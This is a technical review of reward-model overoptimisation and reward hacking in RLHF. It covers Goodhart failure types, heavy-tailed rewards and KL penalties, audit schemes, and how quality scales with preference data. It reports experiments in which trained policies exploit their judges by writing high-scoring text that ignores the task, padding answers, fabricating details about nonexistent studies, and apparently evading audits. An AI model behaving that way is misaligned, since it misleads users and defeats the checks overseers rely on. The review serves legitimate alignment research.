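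*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality under standard best-of-n sampling also rises and then falls as n grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions increased, the selected action was more likely to be one whose score was too high.

Some newer experiments that show a rising proxy and falling accuracy are not clean replications. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. As the proxy rose, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the answers grew until they hit a 256-token limit, which cut off the final yes or no. The proxy was also a hand-written formula, so the experiment provides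 little evidence about how well a learned reward model holds up under optimisation.

The most serious gap in the early experiments was that the policies were too weak to manipulate their judges. Gao and colleagues noted this and warned that their laws might break down once policies could do it. Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges suggest that this has now happened. When policies were trained against judges that reasoned before giving a score, their scores from the gold judge rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, without the usual decline.

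The researchers read the answers of the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to write text that earned high scores without doing what the user asked. The text earned high scores from both the gold judge, a far larger model, and GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. This seems to have depended on how the smaller judges were trained, since those trained on the gold judge's own reasoning led to the runaway scores, while those trained without it led to the ordinary rise and fall. A plausible explanation is that the smaller judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning.

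Even if the gold reward never falls, a better reward model may not have removed the limit, because the policy may be exploiting an error that the proxy and gold models share.

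## Why the score and true quality separate

Optimisation selects answers for their score, so it favours answers that the reward model overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters for the capacity question because more feedback fixes some of these failures but not others.

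### Four types of failure

Regressional failure comes from noise. If the help service's customers rate carelessly, the reward model will score some phrasings slightly too high by chance. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is then probably good, but part of its score is probably due to luck.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation leads to unusual answers for which the score no longer tracks quality. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep scoring answers higher as they get longer, without limit, and the policy will write answers far longer than anyone wants.

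*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible answers. A good answer (quality 0.9) and a fair one (0.6) each make up 49% of the reference policy's output, and a bad one (0.4) makes up 2%. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and quality are positively correlated across the reference policy's output, but the rare bad answer has the highest score. Under best-of-n sampling, average quality rises from 0.74 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.84 at n = 4, then falls to 0.47 at n = 100.

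Causal failure occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score without adding information, even if the answer stays within the ordinary range of lengths.

Adversarial failure requires someone with different aims. For example, a shop that wants to pay fewer refunds could flood the help service with ratings that favour answers that discourage refund claims. Gao and colleagues also count a policy that actively manipulates its reward model as adversarial.

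### Noise alone does not make quality fall

Let X be the quality of a random answer from the reference policy and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is S = X + Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero. To predict quality from the score, write

X = bS + W

and choose b so that the remainder W is uncorrelated with S. This requires b to equal the covariance of X and S divided by the variance of S. The covariance is Var(X), because Z is independent of X, and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). For normal variables like these, uncorrelated means independent, so W averages zero at every score. Therefore

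expected quality at score s = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The slope is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 3, which gives a slope of one quarter. Best-of-n sampling then has these results:

| Answers drawn | Average score of the chosen answer | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
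|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 |
| 10,000 | 7.70 | 1.93 | 5.78 |

At every n, three quarters of the gain in score comes from noise, but the answers keep improving as n grows. Gao and colleagues, who proved the formula, concluded that this kind of noise could not explain why their gold reward fell. They attribute the decline, and so the coefficient β in their fitted laws, mostly to extremal failure. Regressional failure explains why gold reward rises less than proxy reward even early on.

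*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of goal-directed systems, suggests that regressional failure is the easiest type to beat and that one can "just use Bayes". In the table, this would mean dividing every score by four, which turns the misleading 5.02 into an accurate forecast of 1.25. The same answer would still score highest, though, so the choice of answer would not improve. The correction improves the choice only if some scores are noisier than others and the developer knows which.

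### When large errors are common

The result depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and the score is quality plus independent noise. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is good when the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, Laplace with scale 1, or Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

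| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A bad answer needs one more point of error than a good one to reach the same score. With Gaussian noise, that extra point divides the probability by a larger factor as the score rises, so extreme scores are strong evidence of quality. With Laplace noise, the factor is e for every score above 1, so a higher score gives no more information. With Student's t noise, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an extreme score gives almost no information about quality.

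Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that when quality is bounded and the noise is independent of it, the effect of increasing n in best-of-n sampling depends on the noise distribution. As n grows, quality keeps rising under Gaussian noise, levels off under Laplace noise, and eventually returns to the reference policy's average under heavy-tailed noise such as Student's t. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse case, in which the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has and, among the top scores, a higher score goes with lower quality.

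A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this protection can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. With such rewards, a policy can collect enormous rewards from answers so rare that they barely affect the KL divergence.

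For example, suppose that an answer from the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, for any t above 1, and that the extreme scores are all errors. A new policy gives answers that score above 1,000 with a probability of 1%, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Those answers score 1,500 on average, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15. The reference policy gives such answers one time in a billion, so the divergence is about 0.01 × log(10,000,000), minus a small correction, or 0.15 nats. If the threshold is 100,000 and the probability is 0.01%, the reward gain is still about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. True quality hardly changes in either case, because at least 99% of the answers come from the same distribution as the reference policy's. If the scores had been normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats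 could have raised the average by at most 0.55.

The theorem requires the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For true quality to stay near its starting level, quality must be light-tailed, but error and quality need not be independent. The theorem only shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which might allow quality to improve too. A bounded reward rules out the problem. They also proved that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then quality grows without limit as the penalty loosens.

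Another remedy is to replace the KL divergence with a different measure of distance. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence, which rises much more when a policy makes a very rare answer common. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats for the first policy and 16.1 for the second, so the penalty for the trick grows as the answers get rarer. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed cap on the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, which limits the damage but does not make the score more accurate.

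Heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. The best example scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it may have missed worse examples.

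Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues' gold reward fell because the errors in the score depended on quality. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can do harm. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only answers within one standard deviation of the average have noisy scores. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to these middling answers. Under extreme optimisation, quality levels off at one standard deviation above the average instead of growing without limit, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that quality returns to the average.

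Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random if the noise is largest for bad answers, even when all the noise is Gaussian. In one simulation where quality fell, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so average accuracy offers little protection against this failure. They then tested 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models on real answers. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation. But each prompt had only 32 answers, so the tests don't cover much larger n.

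### What overoptimisation proves about capacity

Overoptimisation and capacity limits can each occur without the other, as two small constructed examples show.

The first can be shown with a version of the three-answer example in which the 2% of bad answers consists of twenty different ones, each with a probability of 0.1%. The reward model stores a separate score for every answer, so it has all the capacity it needs. Customers compare each bad answer with the good one three times, and pick the bad answer by mistake 27% of the time. Each bad answer therefore has an 18% chance of winning at least two of its three comparisons and getting a higher score than the good answer. On average, this happens to about four of the twenty.

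Suppose it happens to exactly four, and the others rank below the fair answer. Under best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.88 at n = 7, then falls to 0.73 at n = 100 and 0.41 at n = 1,000. A shortage of data causes this severe overoptimisation. With a reward model of the same size but 101 comparisons for each bad answer, the chance that any particular one wins a majority is below one in a million. Quality then almost certainly rises to 0.9, the best possible level, and stays there.

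For the second construction, suppose that an answer earns half a point for being clear and half a point for giving the correct refund deadline. Half of the reference policy's answers are clear and half give the correct deadline, independently of each other. The reward model recognises clarity perfectly but ignores the deadline. Average quality starts at 0.5, reaches 0.73 when n is 5, and approaches 0.75 as n grows, without ever falling. It can't exceed 0.75 however many comparisons the company collects, while a policy trained on true quality could reach 1. A larger reward model would raise this limit if the current one is too small to represent deadlines, but not if the customers don't know the deadline.

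A robot experiment shows how developers who watch only for a falling success rate could easily miss this second kind of failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scored camera images. Successes rose by 10 percentage points, but attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 11. When they instead used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, successes rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2. The learned reward model distinguished successes from failures well overall, but it hardly distinguished them from wrong-drawer openings. It scored both far above attempts in which the robot achieved little, so both became more common.

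The Proxy Compression Hypothesis, from Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, ties overoptimisation closely to limited capacity. The survey describes the eventual fall in quality as "a structural guarantee" when training optimises a compressed objective. The second construction compresses the objective from two features to one, yet quality never falls. Quality falls only if the answers that optimisation favours are also worse in the respects that the score leaves out, which is common but is a further assumption.

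### Which failures shrink

Manheim and Garrabrant attribute some extremal failures to too few observations and others to a model that is too simple. They regard regressional failure as unavoidable for any imperfect measure. It can still shrink, depending on where the noise comes from. The table applies their categories to a reward model trained on comparisons.

| Failure | More comparisons of the same kind | Larger reward model |
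|---|---|---|
| Regressional, from careless labels | Shrinks | May fit the noise |
| Regressional, from qualities that labels never reflect | Remains | Remains |
| Extremal, from too few examples | Shrinks | May shrink |
| Extremal, from too simple a model | Remains | Shrinks |
| Extremal, from a change in what labels measure | Remains | Remains |
| Causal | Shrinks if the data separate the feature from quality | Shrinks on the same condition |
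| Adversarial | Remains | Remains |

As an example of a change in what labels measure, suppose customers read only the first 300 words of an answer, so their ratings reflect only the mistakes in those words. A policy that learns to write longer answers can then make mistakes after that point without penalty, and collecting more ratings from the same customers would not help.

For causal failures, the variety of the data matters more than the amount. If every long answer in the dataset is also informative, no number of comparisons can show whether people liked the length or the information. A few hundred comparisons between padded and concise versions of the same answer could separate the two.

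Only the failures that neither column's remedy fixes can support the argument that better reward modelling cannot overcome some limit. Most of these failures come from the labels rather than the reward model.

### An experiment on what policies learn to exploit

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), a different team from the survey's, measured how much of the gain in proxy reward was real. They called proxy reward that is not backed by gold reward "rent", the economists' term for income that a firm obtains from a regulator without creating anything of value.

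The team used small models from three families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Models from each family served both as policies and as proxy reward models. The gold reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Judges from a fourth family, Gemma, agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs. The Qwen proxy learned more from the same data, so the team trained it on only 3,000 comparisons, which made it about as accurate as a Llama proxy trained on 20,000. They then trained Qwen and Llama policies against both of these proxies for 600 steps, three times per combination. They used OLMo only in the best-of-n experiments.

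By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no gold reward behind it:

| Policy | Proxy reward model | Share of proxy gain not backed by gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% |

Independent Gaussian noise can't explain this pattern, because it would keep the unbacked share constant during training, at roughly 1 minus the correlation between proxy and gold scores. The correlation was 0.71 for both proxies, so the share would have stayed at about 29%. In the run the team describes in most detail, it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. The proxy evidently became less reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point, as in extremal failure.

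However, gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. In the same run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, and across the experiment it ended at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. The team credits the KL penalty with limiting how far the policies could move. The evidence for this is thin, because a run with a looser penalty lost 0.07 standard deviations, which is within the range of the main runs, and the main policies had already moved between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points. Gold reward may have held up simply because the proxies' mistakes did little to lower it on ordinary prompts.

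The policies also had a serious failure that the average did not show. The team asked them about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made up details in 97% to 100% of cases. Before training, the rate was already 83% for Qwen and 95% for Llama. Training against the Llama proxy reduced the rate to 17% and 30%, but these policies also stopped answering most real factual questions, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. The Qwen policy left 67% of these questions unanswered, up from 10%, and the Llama policy left 98% unanswered, up from 21%. The Llama policy's rate of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

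Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy favoured confident detail, while the Llama proxy favoured signs of diligence such as lists of resources, so policies trained against them developed opposite habits. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked reward when a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% under the Llama proxy. Answers also became longer, growing from 218 to 847 tokens in the most extreme case.

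The proxies also didn't penalise sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, a reply that agreed got about the same proxy reward as one that didn't, but a much lower gold reward. Sycophancy still did not increase with training. This fits the drawer experiment, where a failure became more common only because it scored higher than the behaviour it replaced.

More data made the proxies harder to exploit. Under best-of-n sampling with n = 64, the unbacked share averaged 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Wang and colleagues describe this as an effect of the proxies' capacity, but they varied the amount of data, not the size of the models. Improvement at a fixed model size is evidence against a capacity limit in this range. The second fourfold increase in data lowered the share by 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for the first, but three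 dataset sizes are too few to show whether the share would eventually reach zero or level off above it.

### Frequent mild checks and rare severe ones

The team also tested audits, which bring some gold reward into training. During training, each answer had a probability p of an audit. An audited answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a fine:

reward = gold − F × max(0, proxy − gold − τ)

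Here τ is a tolerance, set so that 90% of the starting policy's answers would escape a fine, and F sets the severity. A standard economic model of crime predicts that only the expected penalty matters, so a small chance of a large fine deters as much as a large chance of a small one. The team therefore kept the expected penalty, p × F, equal to 1 and varied p. They measured success by how often the Gemma judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's.

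| Share of answers audited | Severity F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 100%, gold reward only | 0 | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in frequency added about 4 percentage points to the win rate, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. One likely reason is that when audits were rare, a few answers with very large fines dominated the training updates.

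More frequent audits also put more gold reward into training, which could have helped even without deterrence. To check this, the team audited 5% of answers without fines. The win rate was only 68.0%, so most of the benefit at that frequency came from the fines. They did not run the same check at 20%. Even with an equal expected penalty, auditing 20% of answers takes four times as many gold judgements as auditing 5%, and here it added only half a point. All these runs used a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, so the best frequency may differ with other models.

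The team also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. This gave a win rate of 73.1%, but disagreement between the proxies grew during training, so the audits covered 8% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Per audit, they were about as effective as random ones. A small excess of answers fell just below the audit threshold, which may mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits, though the difference from random audits was not statistically clear.

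## How quality grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how fast the peak in true quality rises with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one, a square-root law, from a mathematical model and then tested it by experiment.

### The law and its proof

The model starts with a large pool of possible answers. The quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each has a probability p of being relevant to any given prompt. Labellers compare M pairs, which the developer chooses without knowing which answers are good or which prompt will come up. The policy uses the results to choose an answer, but it can move at most K nats from a reference policy that ignores quality. On average, its gain over the reference policy is at most

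σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

so whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit.

The K term is the earlier bound for a perfect reward model, so more comparisons can't raise it. Keeping only the best share s of the reference policy's answers uses log(1/s) nats, so a budget of 3 nats is enough to keep only the best 5%. In a normal distribution, the best 5% average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, close to the bound of √6, or about 2.4.

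The M term comes from the answers that nobody compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The results give no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is still the pool average, and choosing it gains nothing. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even if the comparisons identified the best of these with certainty, the gain would only be the expected maximum of about 2pM draws.

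To bound this maximum, call it Z and pick any positive number t. The average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2), since each draw contributes e^(t²σ²/2) on average and the extra 1 allows for falling back on an uncompared answer. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier bound on the gain from moving K nats, with K replaced by log(1 + 2pM). The best choice of t again gives the square root. This half of the proof doesn't rely on labellers only choosing between two answers, so the bound would be the same if they reported the exact quality of both.

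Aouad and colleagues also analysed a simple design that takes √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, because an upper bound on quality can keep rising even if quality does not. If the labels contain no noise, these comparisons reveal the full ranking of the answers. The table shows the bound and the gain from this design when σ and p are both 1 and K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Upper bound on the gain | Answers in the simple design | Gain from the simple design |
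|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 44 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 5.4 | 1,414 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion | 6.5 | 44,721 | 4.2 |

The gains in both columns grow without limit, so this model has no capacity limit. But the first thousandfold increase in data adds 1.5 standard deviations to the bound, and the second adds only 1.2. It would take about 8 trillion comparisons to double the bound reached with a thousand.

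The data's relevance matters as much as its amount, because p multiplies M. If only one compared answer in a thousand is relevant to a typical prompt, a million comparisons improve quality no more than a thousand fully relevant ones.

The same upper bound holds when labellers choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model. For the simple design, Aouad and colleagues rank the answers by the share of comparisons they win, and prove that the loss from noise eventually vanishes. However, their bound on this loss is far too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. If the noise is on the same scale as the spread in quality, the bound falls below one standard deviation only at about 10^70 comparisons. Evidence that noise does little harm at practical sizes therefore has to come from experiments.

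### How far to optimise for a given amount of data

The law also implies that K, the limit on how far the policy can move, should grow like log(pM). Suppose p is 1 and the help service goes from ten thousand ratings to ten million. The M term then rises from 9.9 to 16.8 nats. If the company leaves K at 9.9, the bound on the gain stays at 4.5 standard deviations, although the new ratings could support up to 5.8.

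Aouad and colleagues warn that overoptimisation is a risk if K grows faster than log(pM), but it cannot happen in their model. The proxy reward in their proof is the average quality of an answer given all the comparisons, so the expected proxy and gold rewards are always equal, and extra movement neither helps nor harms. This equality is not guaranteed for a real reward model, so the evidence for the risk comes from experiments like those of Gao and colleagues.

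The rule is also too loose for a developer to use it to choose a setting. The upper bound stops rising once K reaches log(1 + 2pM) nats, but the simple design needs only about half that. With a million comparisons and p = 1, best-of-n sampling takes about 5 million samples per prompt to reach the first value and about 4,000 to reach the second.

A separate analysis supports logarithmic growth but suggests a slower rate. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied best-of-n with a reward model whose root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is ε. They compare the result with a better target policy. A number C measures how rarely the reference policy gives the answers that the target policy prefers. If quality lies between 0 and 1, then up to constant factors best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

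C·log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term is the loss from drawing too few answers and missing the good ones, so it shrinks as n grows. The second term is the loss from overoptimisation. Best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely as before, which can raise the average error from ε to as much as ε√n. The two terms balance when n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm, so cutting the reward model's error to a tenth makes this n about 4.6 times as large.

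Huang and colleagues take the error as given. If its square falls in proportion to 1/M, as in many standard estimation problems, the best n grows like the cube root of M, and K like a third of log M. They also show that much less optimisation is enough if the reference policy reasonably often gives each answer that the target policy uses. The best n then grows only with log(1/ε), and K hardly needs to grow. The two analyses differ partly because one assumes that quality is normally distributed, so there are always rarer and better answers to find, while the other limits quality to between 0 and 1. A developer will probably do better to find the peak by testing than to calculate K from M.

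### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 as the gold model. They took 1,000 training prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used each answer once, which gave 300 pairs to compare per prompt. They then trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

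The test used best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each prompt and n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. Each proxy's peak was the highest average gold reward it reached at any n. Curves of the form a + b·f(M), where M is the number of comparisons, were fitted to these peaks. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks when f(M) was √(log M), 99.0% when it was log M, 80.3% when it was √M and 57.1% when it was M.

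The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled answers. They also tried noisy labels on the two smaller proxies, and √(log M) still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation.

The experiment is good evidence that quality grows very slowly with M, and that it was still growing at 300,000 comparisons. It is weaker evidence for the exact law, because √(log M) and log M have almost the same shape over this range. If both curves start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With the smallest proxy, statistical tests did not distinguish the two, and log M fitted the noisy results slightly better. √(log M) fitted clearly better only with the two larger proxies and noiseless labels. From 300,000 comparisons to a billion, √(log M) predicts a further gain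 about equal to the one already measured, while log M predicts a gain about a third larger.

The fits do not rule out a ceiling either, since none of the four curves tested has one. The curve L − b/M^0.05 has a ceiling at L, but if it matches the square-root law at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, it differs from that law by less than 1% of the total rise everywhere between them. The ceiling then lies above the last point by 2.7 times the measured rise. Gains may also slow faster in larger proxies. The share of variation explained by √(log M) fell from 99.2% with 0.6 billion parameters to 97.2% with 4 billion, and the straighter curves fitted the largest proxy even worse.

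The match between the theory and the experiment is also partly a coincidence, or at least needs another explanation. All the test prompts were new, so no labeller or gold model had compared any of the answers the policy chose from. In the theory, an answer that nobody compared has only average expected quality. The theory allows for learning about it from similar answers only through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. The measured gains came entirely from such generalisation. Each training answer also appeared in just one comparison. If qualities were independent, the winner of a pair would be only 0.56 standard deviations above average, and more such pairs would never raise the gain above that. The reward models evidently learned features that good answers share, and the proof does not show why this learning should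 follow √(log M).

The curve combines the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training. Aouad and colleagues increased M, the number of comparisons, by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so training lasted one step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Adding comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

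The gold rewards were not exactly normal on the four prompts the team examined. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, so the slow growth does not seem to depend on normality. A more important limitation is that the team used no human participants and trained no policies. Reinforcement learning can move a policy by tens or hundreds of nats, far beyond the 8 that best-of-n reached here. The published fits also concern the height of the peak, not its position, so the rule for setting K remains untested.

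### Choosing which answers to compare

The theory assumes that the developer picks all the pairs before seeing any results. Aouad and colleagues left active learning, which picks each pair using earlier results, to future work. A small extension of their proof shows that active learning cannot beat the upper bound if the qualities of answers are independent. In that case, earlier results give no information about an answer that has not been compared, so each new answer is still a random draw from the same distribution, and M comparisons can still include at most 2M answers.

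Active choice can still come closer to the bound than the simple design does. With noiseless labels, a knockout tournament finds the best of 1,001 answers in 1,000 comparisons, for an average gain of 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 for the simple design. With a million comparisons, the gain is 4.9, compared with 3.3.

The developer can improve on the law itself only by exploiting similarities between answers. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies an ideal case in which each item has a known position in a space with d dimensions and people prefer items closer to some unknown ideal point. There are then far fewer possible rankings than if the items were unrelated. With 1,000 items in five dimensions, about 90 yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the ranking, compared with more than 8,500 for unrelated items. The paper proves that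 asking only about pairs whose order is still in doubt takes a number of comparisons proportional to d log n on average, where n is the number of items. With randomly chosen pairs, the developer would need to ask about almost all of the 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 items.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit for a reward model, which only has to identify good answers, not rank all of them exactly. A reward model can also learn from random comparisons which features matter and apply them to answers nobody has compared. Learning these features removes the limit of 2M answers, and choosing comparisons actively speeds up the learning.

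Which pairs are worth comparing depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, wanted to predict the preferred answer in every pair, so they argue for concentrating on near-ties, where either answer could still prove better, rather than simply on the pairs whose difference is most uncertain. If one answer is better by between 1 and 5 points, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the developer already knows which answer to prefer. Their methods needed fewer labels than earlier active methods to train an accurate reward model.

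Resolving near-ties can be a poor way to improve a policy. If two answers differ by 0.01 points, people prefer the better one 50.25% of the time, so identifying it with 95% confidence takes about 108,000 comparisons and gains only 0.01 points. Some answers also seem nearly tied only because labellers can't see the difference between them, and more labels won't reveal it.

Comparing very unequal answers also reveals little. Suppose two excellent answers are 10 and 11 points better than a weak one. In 100,000 comparisons with the weak answer, the first would lose about five times and the second about twice, so the results would barely distinguish them. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 73% of the time. This is one reason the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*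 (2025) proves that deliberate exploration can reduce this to polynomial growth.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of choosing which pairs of answers to compare in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. For each prompt, a small Gemini model wrote 100 answers, and a simulator built on a larger Gemini model compared two of them. The team estimated uncertainty with ten small reward models that shared the same features. One method chose the pair whose outcome the ten models disagreed about most. It did well at first but later fell behind, perhaps because it used comparisons on answers that were uncertain but clearly not the best.

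The most successful method, double Thompson sampling, picked two of the ten reward models at random and compared the answer each one scored highest, so both answers had a chance of being the best. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000. Quality still levelled off under every method. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the capacity of their reward models, but the models were also trained on only the latest 3,200 comparisons, which could have had the same effect.

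*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, also updated the policy during data collection. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with simulated labels. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and compared the pair on which 100 small reward models disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting policy matched one trained in the standard way on 200,000.

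The tenfold saving comes from both active choice and continual updating. To separate the two effects, Asghari and colleagues also ran the continually updated method with randomly chosen pairs. This version did much better than standard training, and active choice improved it further. They predict that with a million comparisons their method would match standard training on a billion, but this extrapolates the standard method's curve to 5,000 times more data than they tested.

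If standard training follows the square-root law, even improvements this large in data efficiency would raise quality only modestly. Making 30,000 comparisons as useful as 300,000 would increase the gain over the reference policy by about 11%, and making a million as useful as a billion would increase it by about 22%.

Choosing pairs well also cannot help if none of the sampled answers is good. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the example of mathematical proofs, where ordinary sampling is unlikely to produce one that is both new and correct. It argues that training should deliberately encourage novel answers.

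Active choice does not always help in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random choice in online DPO, where policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters generated new answers throughout training. Active choice did not consistently improve win rates, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. But it sometimes prevented a collapse. When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid harmful answers using random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average, because some runs failed badly. With active choice, accuracy hardly changed.

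These results don't directly contradict the Google experiments, because the selection rule was very different. Oh and colleagues chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, and then the pairs with the largest difference in reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. Such pairs are the opposite of near-ties, and their labels may be easy to predict. The Google teams used disagreement between many reward models to identify where their system was uncertain. But their labels came from simulators, so the size of the saving with human labellers is still unknown.

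## Reward model size and how much feedback a model can hold

The square-root law has no term for reward model size, but size matters for premise 2 of the argument for a capacity limit, that a reward model extracts only a bounded amount of information from feedback. If the bound comes from having too few parameters, reward models should stop extracting new information as comparisons accumulate, and the smallest should stop first.

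### How many comparisons fit in a model

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison label records only which of two responses won, so it carries at most one bit, and 15 million labels carry at most 15 million bits.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much language models can store by training them from scratch on biographies of invented people. They chose most details at random, such as birth dates, universities and employers, so a model could get them right only by storing them. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must hold. Models of many sizes and designs reached about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and GPT-2 models reached about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times.

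Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no general pattern to learn. They measured how many bits were saved by using the trained model to describe the strings. As the dataset grew, the saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The capacities they list come from models with at most about 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with billions is an extrapolation. Even so, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range.

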